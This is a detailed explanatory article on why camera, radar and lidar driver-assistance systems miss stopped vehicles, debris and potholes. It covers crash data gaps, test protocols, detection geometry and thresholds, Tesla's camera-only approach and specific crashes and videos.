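The 2022 Mach-E, the model in both BlueCruise crashes, performed well in tests by NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme. But their tests with a stopped vehicle were run at lower speeds than the crashes, which happened at 72 and 75 mph. According to the NTSB, NHTSA and IIHS tested emergency braking at up to 25 mph and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph, while NHTSA tested collision warning at up to 45 mph.

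This gap is larger than it looks because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 70 metres from 75 mph. To avoid a crash at the higher speed, the software has to identify the stopped car from about nine times as far away, where it covers far fewer pixels in the camera image. A car can therefore pass every test at 25 mph and still be likely to fail at 75 mph.

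The tests are becoming harder. In April 2025 IIHS published a protocol with speeds of up to 43 mph. Euro NCAP's protocol for assisted driving includes a "cut-out" test, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a second vehicle two or three seconds away. This resembles what may have happened in Philadelphia, but in the test the second vehicle is moving and the test car travels at no more than 56 mph. Euro NCAP has not run this test on a Mach-E.

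A new US safety standard, which most vehicles must meet by September 2029, will go further. Emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night with dipped headlights. Between 62 and 90 mph it will only have to activate, and the standard does not specify how much it must reduce speed.

Even late braking would reduce the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking 146 feet (about 45 metres) away. In a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

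### Why nobody knows the rate

Calculating how often a system misses obstacles requires the number of misses and the number of miles driven with the system on. Neither number is available for the cars people drive.

The largest public source on crashes is a database that NHTSA set up in 2021, when it ordered carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. A carmaker must report a crash if the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The carmaker doesn't have to report a car that runs over debris and drives on with a damaged bumper.

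Carmakers also cannot report crashes they do not know about. The NTSB found that by December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. These counts depend on how each company learns of crashes, so they cannot be used to compare crash rates. Tesla's cars notify the company over the mobile network after many serious crashes, while Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB about a month later.

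A shortage of equipped cars can't explain the low numbers either. The NTSB cites a study of nine carmakers, not including Tesla, that found lane centring on 54 per cent of their 2023 models. The NTSB concluded that the database probably undercounts crashes with Level 2 systems in use.

Tesla's own crash count is also incomplete. According to NHTSA, the company receives crash data mainly when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires, and only if the car has a signal and its antenna survives. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot for which the cars had sent Tesla no data.

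Data on the miles driven with these systems on is also missing. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report those miles. In 2020, the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

Tesla publishes crash rates per mile with and without Autopilot, but they mostly count crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) quotes a witness in the Benavides case who said that Tesla had corrected figures on its website that had been wrong for four years. The errors affected only the figures for driving without Autopilot, and Tesla had given no explanation. Even correct figures would be hard to interpret if drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

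IIHS avoided some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without Level 2 systems, and found no reduction in crashes from the added steering assistance. But the study covered Nissan and BMW models from 2019 or earlier, and comparing whole cars does not show how often the system was on or what it missed.

Drivers hide a larger part of the problem by catching misses before they cause crashes. The number of crashes caused by missed obstacles is roughly the number of dangerous misses multiplied by the share that drivers fail to catch. Suppose a system misses 1,000 obstacles in its path. If drivers catch 99 per cent of them, there are ten crashes, and if they catch 99.9 per cent, there is one. A low crash count can therefore reflect a system that rarely misses anything or drivers who watch it closely.

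The same selection applies to drivers, because the crash files NHTSA reviewed leave out those who braked in time and avoided a crash. NHTSA's finding that 82 per cent braked late or not at all therefore does not mean that most drivers fail to react to a missed obstacle.

Counting takeovers would capture some of these rescues, but a takeover does not prove that the system missed anything, because a sensible driver brakes before finding out whether the car will. To separate misses from cautious braking, an engineer would need to compare the camera footage with the list of objects that the car's perception system reported at the time, then work out what the car would have done. US carmakers do not have to record such a list, even when the car crashes. Since July 2022, the EU has required new models to store the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to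 propose a similar extension of its own rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

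## Why does a camera system miss an object in plain view?

A camera can record an obstacle clearly while the software treats the lane as empty. This can happen because the training data included few objects of that kind, because the object is about as bright as its surroundings, or because the software misjudges its distance or detects it in only some frames. Radar could catch some of these obstacles if designers let the car brake on radar alone, but this would cause more unnecessary braking.

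### Objects that rarely appear in the training data

A detection network can report only the classes it has learned. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) notes that a detector may miss an unfamiliar object or assign it to a familiar class with a high score. The paper's examples include a dead animal on the road and things that have fallen from buildings in the narrow streets of Barcelona or Naples. Mistaking a fallen crate for a car is usually safer than missing it, because the software treats a car as an obstacle.

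A familiar object can be just as hard to recognise from an unfamiliar side. The trailer at Williston was ordinary, but it was side-on to the Tesla, whose camera chip had learned to classify vehicles from images of their rears.

More data helps with objects that are rare but do recur. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter demanding documents from Tesla, quotes a post in which the company stated that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day, so the fleet would pass an object that appears once in 100 million miles about twice a day. Engineers still have to find those moments in the recordings, and they can't search for a detection if the car missed the object.

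Some of the objects a camera system encounters are one of a kind. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, said that engineers cannot train a system for unique cases and that each addition of data helps less than the last. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich said in the same article that cutting a system's mistakes to a tenth takes "a gigantic effort", even when it already works 99 per cent of the time.

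### Low contrast and glare

Glare weakens the contrast that makes an object stand out. Suppose the road behind a stopped car has a brightness of 120 units and the car 100, a difference of 17 per cent. When low sun shines into the lens, light scatters across the whole image. If this adds 1,000 units everywhere, the values become 1,120 and 1,100, and the difference falls below 2 per cent. The image still contains the car, but its outline may be no stronger than the random noise in the pixels. Fog and dust have a similar effect, and they also block some of the light from the object.

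NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in glare, fog or dust. The agency learned of other crashes from Tesla's answers, in which the system missed or lost track of a vehicle ahead.

Tesla says it has solved the glare problem with "direct photon counting", which appears to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements rather than a processed picture. Raw measurements could preserve small differences that ordinary image processing discards, but they cannot restore detail where a pixel has reached its maximum value. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

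### A wrong distance from a single camera

A single camera can estimate distance from apparent size. An object of height H at distance Z appears h = f × H / Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software measures h but needs H to work out Z. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25 metres. If the child is half as tall as the adult, both appear equally tall in the image.

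The estimate also becomes less precise with distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 30 pixels tall at 100 metres, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by about 3 metres. At 50 metres, the same error shifts it by less than a metre. Apparent size is of little use for estimating the distance to an object whose real height is unknown.

The software can also judge an object's distance from the point where it touches the road, because on a flat road nearer points appear lower in the image. This method assumes that objects stand on the road, so it fails when the visible lower edge is off the ground. The lower edge of the trailer at Delray Beach was 1.1 metres above the road. To a camera mounted at 1.4 metres, that edge seen from 50 metres away lines up with a point on the road 233 metres away. No evidence shows that the Tesla misjudged the trailer's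 distance in this way.

Motion gives a third clue. Dividing an object's apparent size by its growth rate gives the time to impact, whatever the object's real size. But at 33 metres per second (about 74 mph) and a distance of 100 metres, the 30-pixel car grows by only 0.3 pixels between frames at 36 frames a second. The software has to track the car for a while to measure this growth reliably.

Two cameras mounted far enough apart can triangulate an object's distance even if its size is unknown. Weinberger thought that Tesla's front cameras were too close together for this, and that the company instead trained its networks on huge numbers of images to pick up depth cues. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company called NODAR that develops triangulating cameras, told IEEE Spectrum that such learned estimates are more likely to go wrong in ambiguous scenes. He has a commercial interest in this claim, though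 the geometry supports it.

### Detections that come and go

A detector can find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, although the two look almost the same. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used this behaviour to look for misses in driving video. They tracked each detected object into the next frame and listed the cases where the tracker still had the object but the detector no longer reported it. Detectors often dropped objects that had barely moved. The detectors also missed objects in one image of a stereo pair that they had found in the other.

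The cut-off for detection scores helps explain this. If the software discards every detection that scores below 0.50, an object whose score drops from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears from the output, even though the network's estimate has hardly changed. The detectors in the study are now old, but any detector with a cut-off can flicker this way.

A tracker can bridge a short gap in detection by treating the object as still there. If it does this for too long, the car will react to objects that have gone. The tracker also can't follow an object until the detector has found it once. In an example from Ramanagopal and colleagues, a car pulls out of a driveway. If the detector finds it ten frames late, the collision may already have happened.

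### Why cars discount radar echoes from stationary objects

Radar avoids the problems of glare and distance estimation, but designers have to decide which of its echoes matter. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla announced that it would make radar a primary sensor that could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reprints the company's explanation of why this was hard.

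The strength of a radar echo is a poor guide to whether hitting the object would matter. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dish shape amplifies the echo, so a discarded drinks can with its hollow base facing the car can look like a large obstacle. Wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to radar.

Overhead signs and bridges are harder still. When a car is 150 metres from a sign mounted 5 metres above its radar, the sign is less than 2 degrees above straight ahead. Ordinary car radar has difficulty measuring such small vertical angles. Where the road dips under a bridge, the bridge is straight ahead of the car. Tesla wrote that by the time the car is close enough to tell whether it will pass underneath, it is too late to brake.

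Tesla's solution was to have its cars record the positions of stationary radar objects. If several cars drove safely past an object, the company would add its location to a list of objects to ignore. The car would brake mildly on radar alone once the data showed that false braking would be rare, and would brake fully when the calculated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 per cent. Such a list could cause a car to miss a truck stopped directly beneath a listed bridge.

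According to the announcement, the car would "almost always" brake correctly, even for an unknown object in zero visibility. The crash at Delray Beach two and a half years later is evidence against that claim, because the car's emergency braking still worked only when the camera and radar agreed.

Cars with driver assistance still run into stopped vehicles. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars with a device from comma.ai. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles and that 11 people were injured.

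### How sure should the car be before it brakes?

A camera running at 36 frames a second produces 129,600 frames an hour. Suppose the software wrongly reports an obstacle in only one frame in 100,000. If the car braked on every report, it would brake needlessly about 1.3 times an hour. If a real obstacle blocked the lane once every 1,000 hours, the car would brake needlessly about 1,300 times for each real obstacle.

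Designers can require the software to detect an obstacle in several frames before accepting it as real. Requiring five in a row removes nearly all errors that last for a single frame. It helps much less with a shadow or a bridge that looks like an obstacle in every frame, because the software makes the same mistake five times.

The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. Five frames take 0.14 seconds, in which a car at 33 metres per second travels 4.6 metres. The delay is this short only if the software detects the obstacle in every frame. The table shows the average wait for five detections in a row when the software misses the obstacle in some frames, assuming that each frame is an independent trial.

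| Share of frames in which the software detects the obstacle | Average wait | Distance travelled at 33 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 s | 4.6 m |
| 90% | 0.19 s | 6.4 m |
| 70% | 0.46 s | 15 m |
| 50% | 1.7 s | 57 m |

The rule causes the longest delay for the obstacles that are hardest to detect. A looser rule, such as requiring detection in three out of five frames, shortens the wait but lets more false alarms through.

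The score a detector gives an object is also hard to interpret. Ramanagopal and colleagues could use a cut-off of 0.5 for two of their detectors but needed 0.98 for a third, because it gave high scores to many objects that weren't there. They also noted that misses greatly outnumbered false alarms in the best detectors of the time, and that test drivers notice false alarms more easily because the car stops or swerves. Customers notice them too, and NDTV's *Tesla Drops Radar; Is Autopilot System Safe?* mentions drivers who complained of "phantom braking" when their Teslas stopped abruptly under bridges. Drivers may not complain about a miss they catch, so designers are mostly under pressure to reduce false alarms.

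In a simple model of when a car should brake, let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, H the harm of hitting it, and F the harm of braking hard for nothing. Braking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is greater than F / (F + H). If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake once p exceeds about 0.1 per cent.

If a driver catches some of the misses, not braking does less harm, so the threshold for braking rises. It is about 1 per cent with a driver who catches 90 per cent of them, and 50 per cent with one who catches 99.9 per cent. A threshold of 99.99 per cent would make sense only if drivers failed to catch only about one miss in ten million. Tesla's 2016 plan was less extreme, because the car would start to brake mildly at lower certainty. Carmakers need not choose their thresholds this way, but in this model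 a designer who overestimates drivers will set the threshold too high.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off, requesting details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on the number of missed detections. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete that answer.

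### Marking space as filled without naming the object

Occupancy prediction is meant to detect obstacles without having to recognise them. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is empty or filled. In principle, it can mark the voxels containing a fallen crate as filled even if the network has no category for crates, and the planning software can then steer around them.

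In most research models, however, the network learns shape and name together. *AdaOcc* (2026), a paper on occupancy prediction for robots and other moving machines, gives the standard definition, in which each voxel is labeled 0 if it is empty or with the number of a known class if it is filled. A network trained this way has no label for an unfamiliar object. It may give the object's voxels the wrong class, which still marks the space as filled, or label them 0, which marks it as empty. *LOC* (2025) states that occupancy models typically learn a fixed set of classes and cannot handle unknown categories.

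One remedy researchers have tried is open-vocabulary models, which *O3N* (2026) reviews. These models learn links between images and language, so a user can ask where the "mattress" is without having labelled any mattresses in 3D. This makes the system less dependent on a fixed list of names, although someone still has to think of the right word. *ProOOD* (2026) instead tries to make the occupancy model flag objects that are unlike its training data.

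Camera systems can also work less well in new surroundings. According to *OccAny* (2026), existing methods depend on labelled data from the setting where they will run and on knowing the cameras' exact positions, which limits how well they work elsewhere. The paper's model does not need those positions, and it was competitive with self-supervised models trained on data from the test setting. This is progress in adapting to new settings, but it does not measure how many unusual obstacles the model finds.

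Even a perfectly trained occupancy network can miss an obstacle because of glare or low contrast, since it infers filled space from the same camera pixels. It can also miss obstacles that are small compared with its voxels. If the voxels are 40 centimetres on a side, a plank 10 centimetres high fills only a quarter of a voxel's height and can be mistaken for road surface. The network can miss a pothole too, because a pothole is a gap in the road rather than something that fills space. The grid's range is another limit. At a motorway speed of 33 metres per second, a car covers 40 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 68 metres to stop under hard braking, so a grid that reached only 40 metres ahead would register an obstacle too late for the car to stop before it.

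The trade-off between misses and false alarms also remains. The network estimates the probability that each voxel is filled, and designers must choose how high that probability has to be for the voxel to count as filled. The planning software then has to react to filled space with no information about whether it contains a concrete block or a plastic bag.

### How researchers test for unfamiliar obstacles

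Researchers call objects that are unlike the training data "out of distribution". *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a typical test. The detection method learns from street scenes with objects from unrelated photographs pasted in at random sizes and places. It is then tested on five sets of images it has not seen. Three contain mainly animals and unusual vehicles, and two contain small obstacles on the road, such as boxes and debris.

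The method scores every pixel for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those above a cut-off. One standard measure is the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. In an image of two million pixels, even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels in every frame, which later software would have to filter out.

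Counting pixels also favours large objects. Suppose a test contains one nearby obstacle that covers 9,500 pixels and ten distant ones that cover 50 pixels each. A method that finds only the nearby obstacle has caught 95 per cent of the pixels but missed ten of the eleven obstacles. At motorway speed, the car has time to stop only for the distant ones. A good benchmark score therefore cannot be converted into misses per mile.

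Work published in 2026 is aimed at some of these gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* aims to detect whole objects, again by training on artificial examples. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* combines a large general-purpose vision model with depth estimated from one camera, and needs no extra training. *WayPOP* is a benchmark for tracking unfamiliar objects over time, which is closer to what a moving car has to do.

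The problem is still unsolved. *2COOOL* (2025), the description of a research workshop on hazards outside the training labels, states that current self-driving systems detect predefined objects well in familiar conditions but often struggle with unexpected ones. It adds that even datasets with dozens of categories have too few rare examples to measure performance on such events. The workshop's organisers have a reason to stress the difficulty of their subject, but recent crashes are consistent with their claims.

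### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and later switched it off in older cars. Most other makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems have kept a second kind of sensor.

Tesla's main argument for using cameras without radar is that a poor second sensor makes the whole system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. In another post, quoted by InsideEVs, he asked "which one do you believe?" when radar and cameras disagree. He chose the cameras, saying they are more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, pointed to false radar readings from manhole covers and overpasses. Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras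 and neural networks should suffice. Weinberger noted that cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, so every car can collect data.

Karpathy presented evidence for this at a 2021 computer-vision conference, covered in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). He said that the camera-only system, trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, clearly outperformed the older system, which also used radar. In one example, the older software picked up a stationary vehicle at 110 metres, while the camera-only software began to slow the car at 180 metres. But this was Tesla's own comparison, and the company had improved the network at the same time as it removed the radar. The result shows that a good camera system can beat a mediocre combination of camera and radar, but it doesn't rule out that radar would have improved the new network too.

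The case for a second sensor depends on its errors being unrelated to the camera's. Pollefeys told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 100, radar misses one in 20, and their errors are unrelated. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses one obstacle in 2,000.

That benefit disappears if both sensors must agree before the car brakes. With the same numbers, the car would miss about six obstacles in 100, more than with cameras alone, although it would also brake needlessly less often. This requirement for agreement explains much of the dispute. The Teslas in the Florida crashes followed such a rule, so their radar could not act as an independent check. Those crashes therefore provide little evidence of what radar could do if a car relied on it more, though that would also bring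 back false alarms from bridges and drinks cans.

Musk may have accepted part of the case for radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, says he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar plus cameras would beat cameras alone, but insisted that no satisfactory radar existed. If this third-hand account is accurate, the remaining disagreement is about whether today's radars are good enough.

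Some evidence supports camera-only systems in clear conditions. In May 2026 the Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). Radar also did not prevent crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where Fords with both cameras and radar hit stopped vehicles.

The case for relying only on cameras is weakest in poor visibility. Glare, fog and dust played a part in all nine crashes that NHTSA is investigating, and they affect radar much less. But nobody has published crash rates for similar cars with and without radar in those conditions, so we don't know how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

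Tesla may hold better evidence. It has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title sounds like an admission, but the contents would have to confirm that. NHTSA has also asked for the test records behind the document and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, which Tesla had until 23 September 2026 to supply.

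### What cars with lidar still miss

Lidar measures shape without having to recognise an object, so it should help with unfamiliar obstacles. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, calls lidar promising for this purpose but found relatively little research and no dedicated benchmark. The expected advantage is therefore based more on physics than on measured results.

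The best-documented failure of a car with lidar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms.

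Waymo's lidar-equipped taxis have hit obstacles too. In 2025 the company recalled the software on about 1,200 of them after minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Lidar would probably have helped most with the white trailers in Florida, which were large, solid and hard for the camera to classify. In Tempe the sensors had already detected the pedestrian, and the errors came from the software that classified her and determined when to brake.

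## Can these systems see potholes and debris?

Cameras can detect potholes, but at motorway speed usually too late for the car to avoid them. Debris is visible from farther away because it sticks up from the road, yet Teslas using Full Self-Driving have hit a steel ramp and driven over a log without braking. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing software that it says is better at detecting both potholes and debris. The release notes include no figures for either, and the driver still has to watch for whatever the car misses.

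### Why a hole is harder to see than a box

A box on the road faces the camera. A hole lies flat, so the camera looks across it at a shallow angle and its opening appears as a thin strip. For a camera at height h, the line of sight to the near edge of a hole at distance d slopes down by about h/d radians. If the hole has length L, the line to its far edge slopes down by about h/(d + L). The difference is the angle that the hole covers from top to bottom in the image:

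hL / (d(d + L))

A camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road, with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, would show a 0.6-metre-long pothole as less than one pixel tall at 40 metres and about five pixels tall at 15 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers those distances in 1.4 and 0.5 seconds.

An upright object of height H at distance d covers an angle of about H/d, which shrinks much more slowly with distance than the angle the hole covers. The table compares the hole with a box 15 centimetres tall, seen through the same camera.

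| Distance | Height of the hole in the image | Height of the box in the image | Time to reach it at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.2 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 2.9 s |
| 40 m | 0.8 pixels | 5.5 pixels | 1.4 s |
| 20 m | 3 pixels | 11 pixels | 0.7 s |
| 15 m | 5 pixels | 15 pixels | 0.5 s |

Doubling the distance halves the height of the box in the image but cuts the height of the hole to about a quarter. Doubling the camera's pixels in each direction therefore extends the range at which the hole is a given number of pixels high by only about 40 per cent.

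The camera also can't show how deep a distant hole is. From 15 metres away, its line of sight over the near edge meets the far wall less than 6 centimetres below the road surface. Any hole deeper than that has the same outline in the image, whether it would jolt the car or break a wheel.

Lidar has the same difficulty because its beams also meet the road at a shallow angle. In tests on off-road ground robots, lidar detected holes only from less than 10 metres away. Radar is little help because a hole in tarmac has no raised surface to return a strong echo.

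### Shadows, water and patched asphalt

When a hole is only a few pixels tall, the software has to rely mostly on its brightness and texture. The shadow of a branch can produce the same dark strip on an undamaged road. A hole entirely in shade may look almost the same as the tarmac around it.

Water hides a hole's walls and floor, which are the best clues to its depth. It also reflects the sky, so a flooded pothole can appear bright instead of dark. A shallow puddle on a level road looks much the same.

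Fresh asphalt is darker than old asphalt, so a filled pothole can still look like a hole. Manhole covers and tar seams cause similar confusion. A car that braked or steered for every dark patch would have many false alarms, which designers try to avoid.

### The steel ramp in California, September 2025

*Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a September 2025 attempt by Justin Demaree, who runs the YouTube channel Bearded Tesla Guy, and a friend to cross the United States on Full Self-Driving. About 60 miles from their start in San Diego, their nearly new Model Y was travelling at roughly 75 mph when it hit a metal ramp lying on the motorway and briefly left the ground. Full Self-Driving did not brake or swerve.

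Both men were looking at the road, and their own video shows what happened. The passenger noticed the object well in advance and said it "looks like roadkill", according to Futurism's *Bumpy Road*. As they got closer, they could see it was solid. The car-news site Carscoops puts the warning time at eight seconds and the speed at 76 mph, so the ramp was about 270 metres away when it came into view. A driver who reacted in two seconds and braked hard would have stopped in about 140 metres.

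The accounts differ on when the driver acted. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) reports that his hands were off the wheel until the last second, while Futurism reports that he intervened only after the car had landed. Carscoops wrote that he seemed to be waiting for the system to detect the object and steer around it. If so, he saw the obstacle but wrongly assumed that the car would avoid it. The passenger's guess may have contributed, since a driver has less reason to brake hard for a small dead animal than for a piece of steel.

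Nobody has published data from the car, so it is unclear whether the software missed the ramp or detected it and judged it safe to drive over. Distance alone does not explain the failure. If the ramp was 20 centimetres high, it would have been about one pixel tall at 270 metres in the camera described above, but about four pixels tall at 72 metres, where hard braking could still have stopped the car. The ramp would have appeared larger as the car got closer, but the car still didn't slow down.

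The impact broke a bracket on the front sway bar, which limits how far the car leans in bends. At the next charging stop, the battery would not charge. CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip* (2025) gives the full repair cost as $22,275.82, but the ramp did not cause all of that damage. According to Dnistran, the battery accounted for about $17,000, and Tesla replaced it under warranty because its error codes showed a fault from before the crash. A technician thought the impact might have made that fault worse.

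### A log and a fallen tree

Two videos posted on 21 August 2026 show similar failures at lower speed. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that drove over a log at 32 mph on a wet, foggy country road without braking or swerving. The car was running a reduced version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla made for its older Hardware 3 computer. Fog may have hidden the log for a while, but a car braking hard from 32 mph can stop in about 13 metres on a dry road, or perhaps twice that on a wet one.

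In the other video, a car on Full Self-Driving approached a fallen tree at night and did not slow down, so the driver stopped it himself. InsideEVs reports that he drove up to the same tree three more times, with the same result. Four identical outcomes suggest that the software consistently failed to treat the tree as an obstacle, which is more worrying than a momentary lapse in detection.

Jalopnik reports that in a test by the car-review company Edmunds, a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris in the road, and the tester had to steer around it.

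These cases don't show how often cars hit debris, because people are more likely to post a video of a failure than of an ordinary drive. Companies also select their examples. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes how an owner, David Moss, drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervening, as part of a streak of over 12,000 miles. Even if Tesla had picked him at random before he set off, 12,000 miles without an intervention would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was no higher than about one intervention per 4,000 miles, a distance many drivers cover in a few months. It is also unknown how much debris he met.

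All of these cars were Teslas, but that does not show that other makes do better. Tesla came first in a large Chinese road test of driver-assistance systems in 2025, though its cars made strange errors there too (Dow, 2026, *Tesla FSD can soon avoid potholes, says Elon Musk*).

### What Tesla claims about potholes in 2026

Musk has been talking about pothole avoidance since 2019, when he agreed with an owner that it would "definitely" improve Autopilot. Tesla began listing the feature as an upcoming improvement in April 2026, and Musk wrote on 30 August that it was "coming soon", according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk Says Tesla FSD Pothole Avoidance Is Coming Soon*. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, list it as "Add pothole avoidance". In October Phil Duan, a director at Tesla AI, said the improvement was on its way, according to *Проблемы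 с ямами и навигацией* (2026), a Russian news article.

On 21 November Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving to a first group of customers, with a wider release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes, which list improved detection of potholes, road debris, chains and small animals, and "avoidance of deep standing water". Tesla had promised earlier in the year that the system would avoid potholes, but in these notes it claims only to detect them better.

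Early evidence from the road is inconclusive. In the months before version 15, owners occasionally saw their cars steer slightly around large potholes, and one car steered so that a damaged patch passed between its wheels. International Business Times Australia notes that the software may have treated the damage as a generic obstacle without recognising a pothole. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes a reviewer's 18 hours with version 15, in which the car met few potholes but drove over many manhole covers without trying to avoid them. That may have been correct, since a level manhole cover does no harm.

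Tesla also claims that version 15 improves the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold. It has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new version with, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), an article on a Malaysian car-news site. So the claim can't be used to estimate how many potholes or pieces of debris the system would miss. Tesla also has not said whether Hardware 3 cars, such as the one that hit the log, will get version 15, according to the article.

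The owner's manual is more cautious. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists "Debris in the road", which would include a ramp, among the situations where the driver may need to intervene, and states that the list is incomplete. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds that features may not work as intended in poor visibility, in bright light or where the road's elevation changes significantly.

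According to its release notes, version 15 also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Attention matters most at higher speeds, because the driver has less time to notice a missed obstacle.

### Maps and suspension sensors

A car can also detect potholes with sensors in its suspension, which measure how far or how sharply each wheel moves. These sensors register a hole only when a wheel drops into it, so the front wheel has already taken the impact. At 100 km/h, the rear wheel of a car with 2.9 metres between its axles reaches the same hole about a tenth of a second later. Electronically controlled dampers could adjust in that time and soften the second jolt, but the car could not steer around the hole.

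A car whose camera detects a pothole too late to avoid it could still add the hole to a map shared with other cars. Those cars could then slow down or change lanes hundreds of metres before the hole, even in darkness or when water had filled it. In February 2020, Musk answered "Yes" when someone asked whether Teslas could build and share "micro-maps" of features such as potholes.

However, at least one car has to find each hole first, and the map goes out of date when a hole opens or a crew repairs one. A car may also steer into the hole it was meant to avoid if the recorded location is off by 2 metres sideways. Slowing down is safer than steering when the location is uncertain.

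Maps are much less useful for debris. A ramp that fell off a truck a minute ago will not be on the map unless another car has already reported it, and once someone clears it away, the entry causes false alarms.

### From a detection score to a missed pothole

Researchers usually test pothole detectors on labelled images. The detector draws a box around each hole it finds, and the box typically counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. This test is demanding for distant holes because they look small in the image. If the labelled box is five pixels tall and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too high, the overlap is only 43 per cent and the detection counts as a miss. For a nearby hole 50 pixels tall, the same error would leave an overlap of 92 per cent.

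A high average score can therefore come mainly from holes close to the camera. To predict whether a car will avoid a pothole, we need to know how far away the detector can reliably find it. As a rough guide, research on off-road robots in the early 2000s found that stereo cameras needed a trench to be at least six pixels tall for reliable detection, even in ideal conditions. With the camera described above, the hole would be six pixels tall at about 14 metres. Modern neural networks may need fewer pixels, but they also have to cope with shadows and patches that the robots' test trenches did not have.

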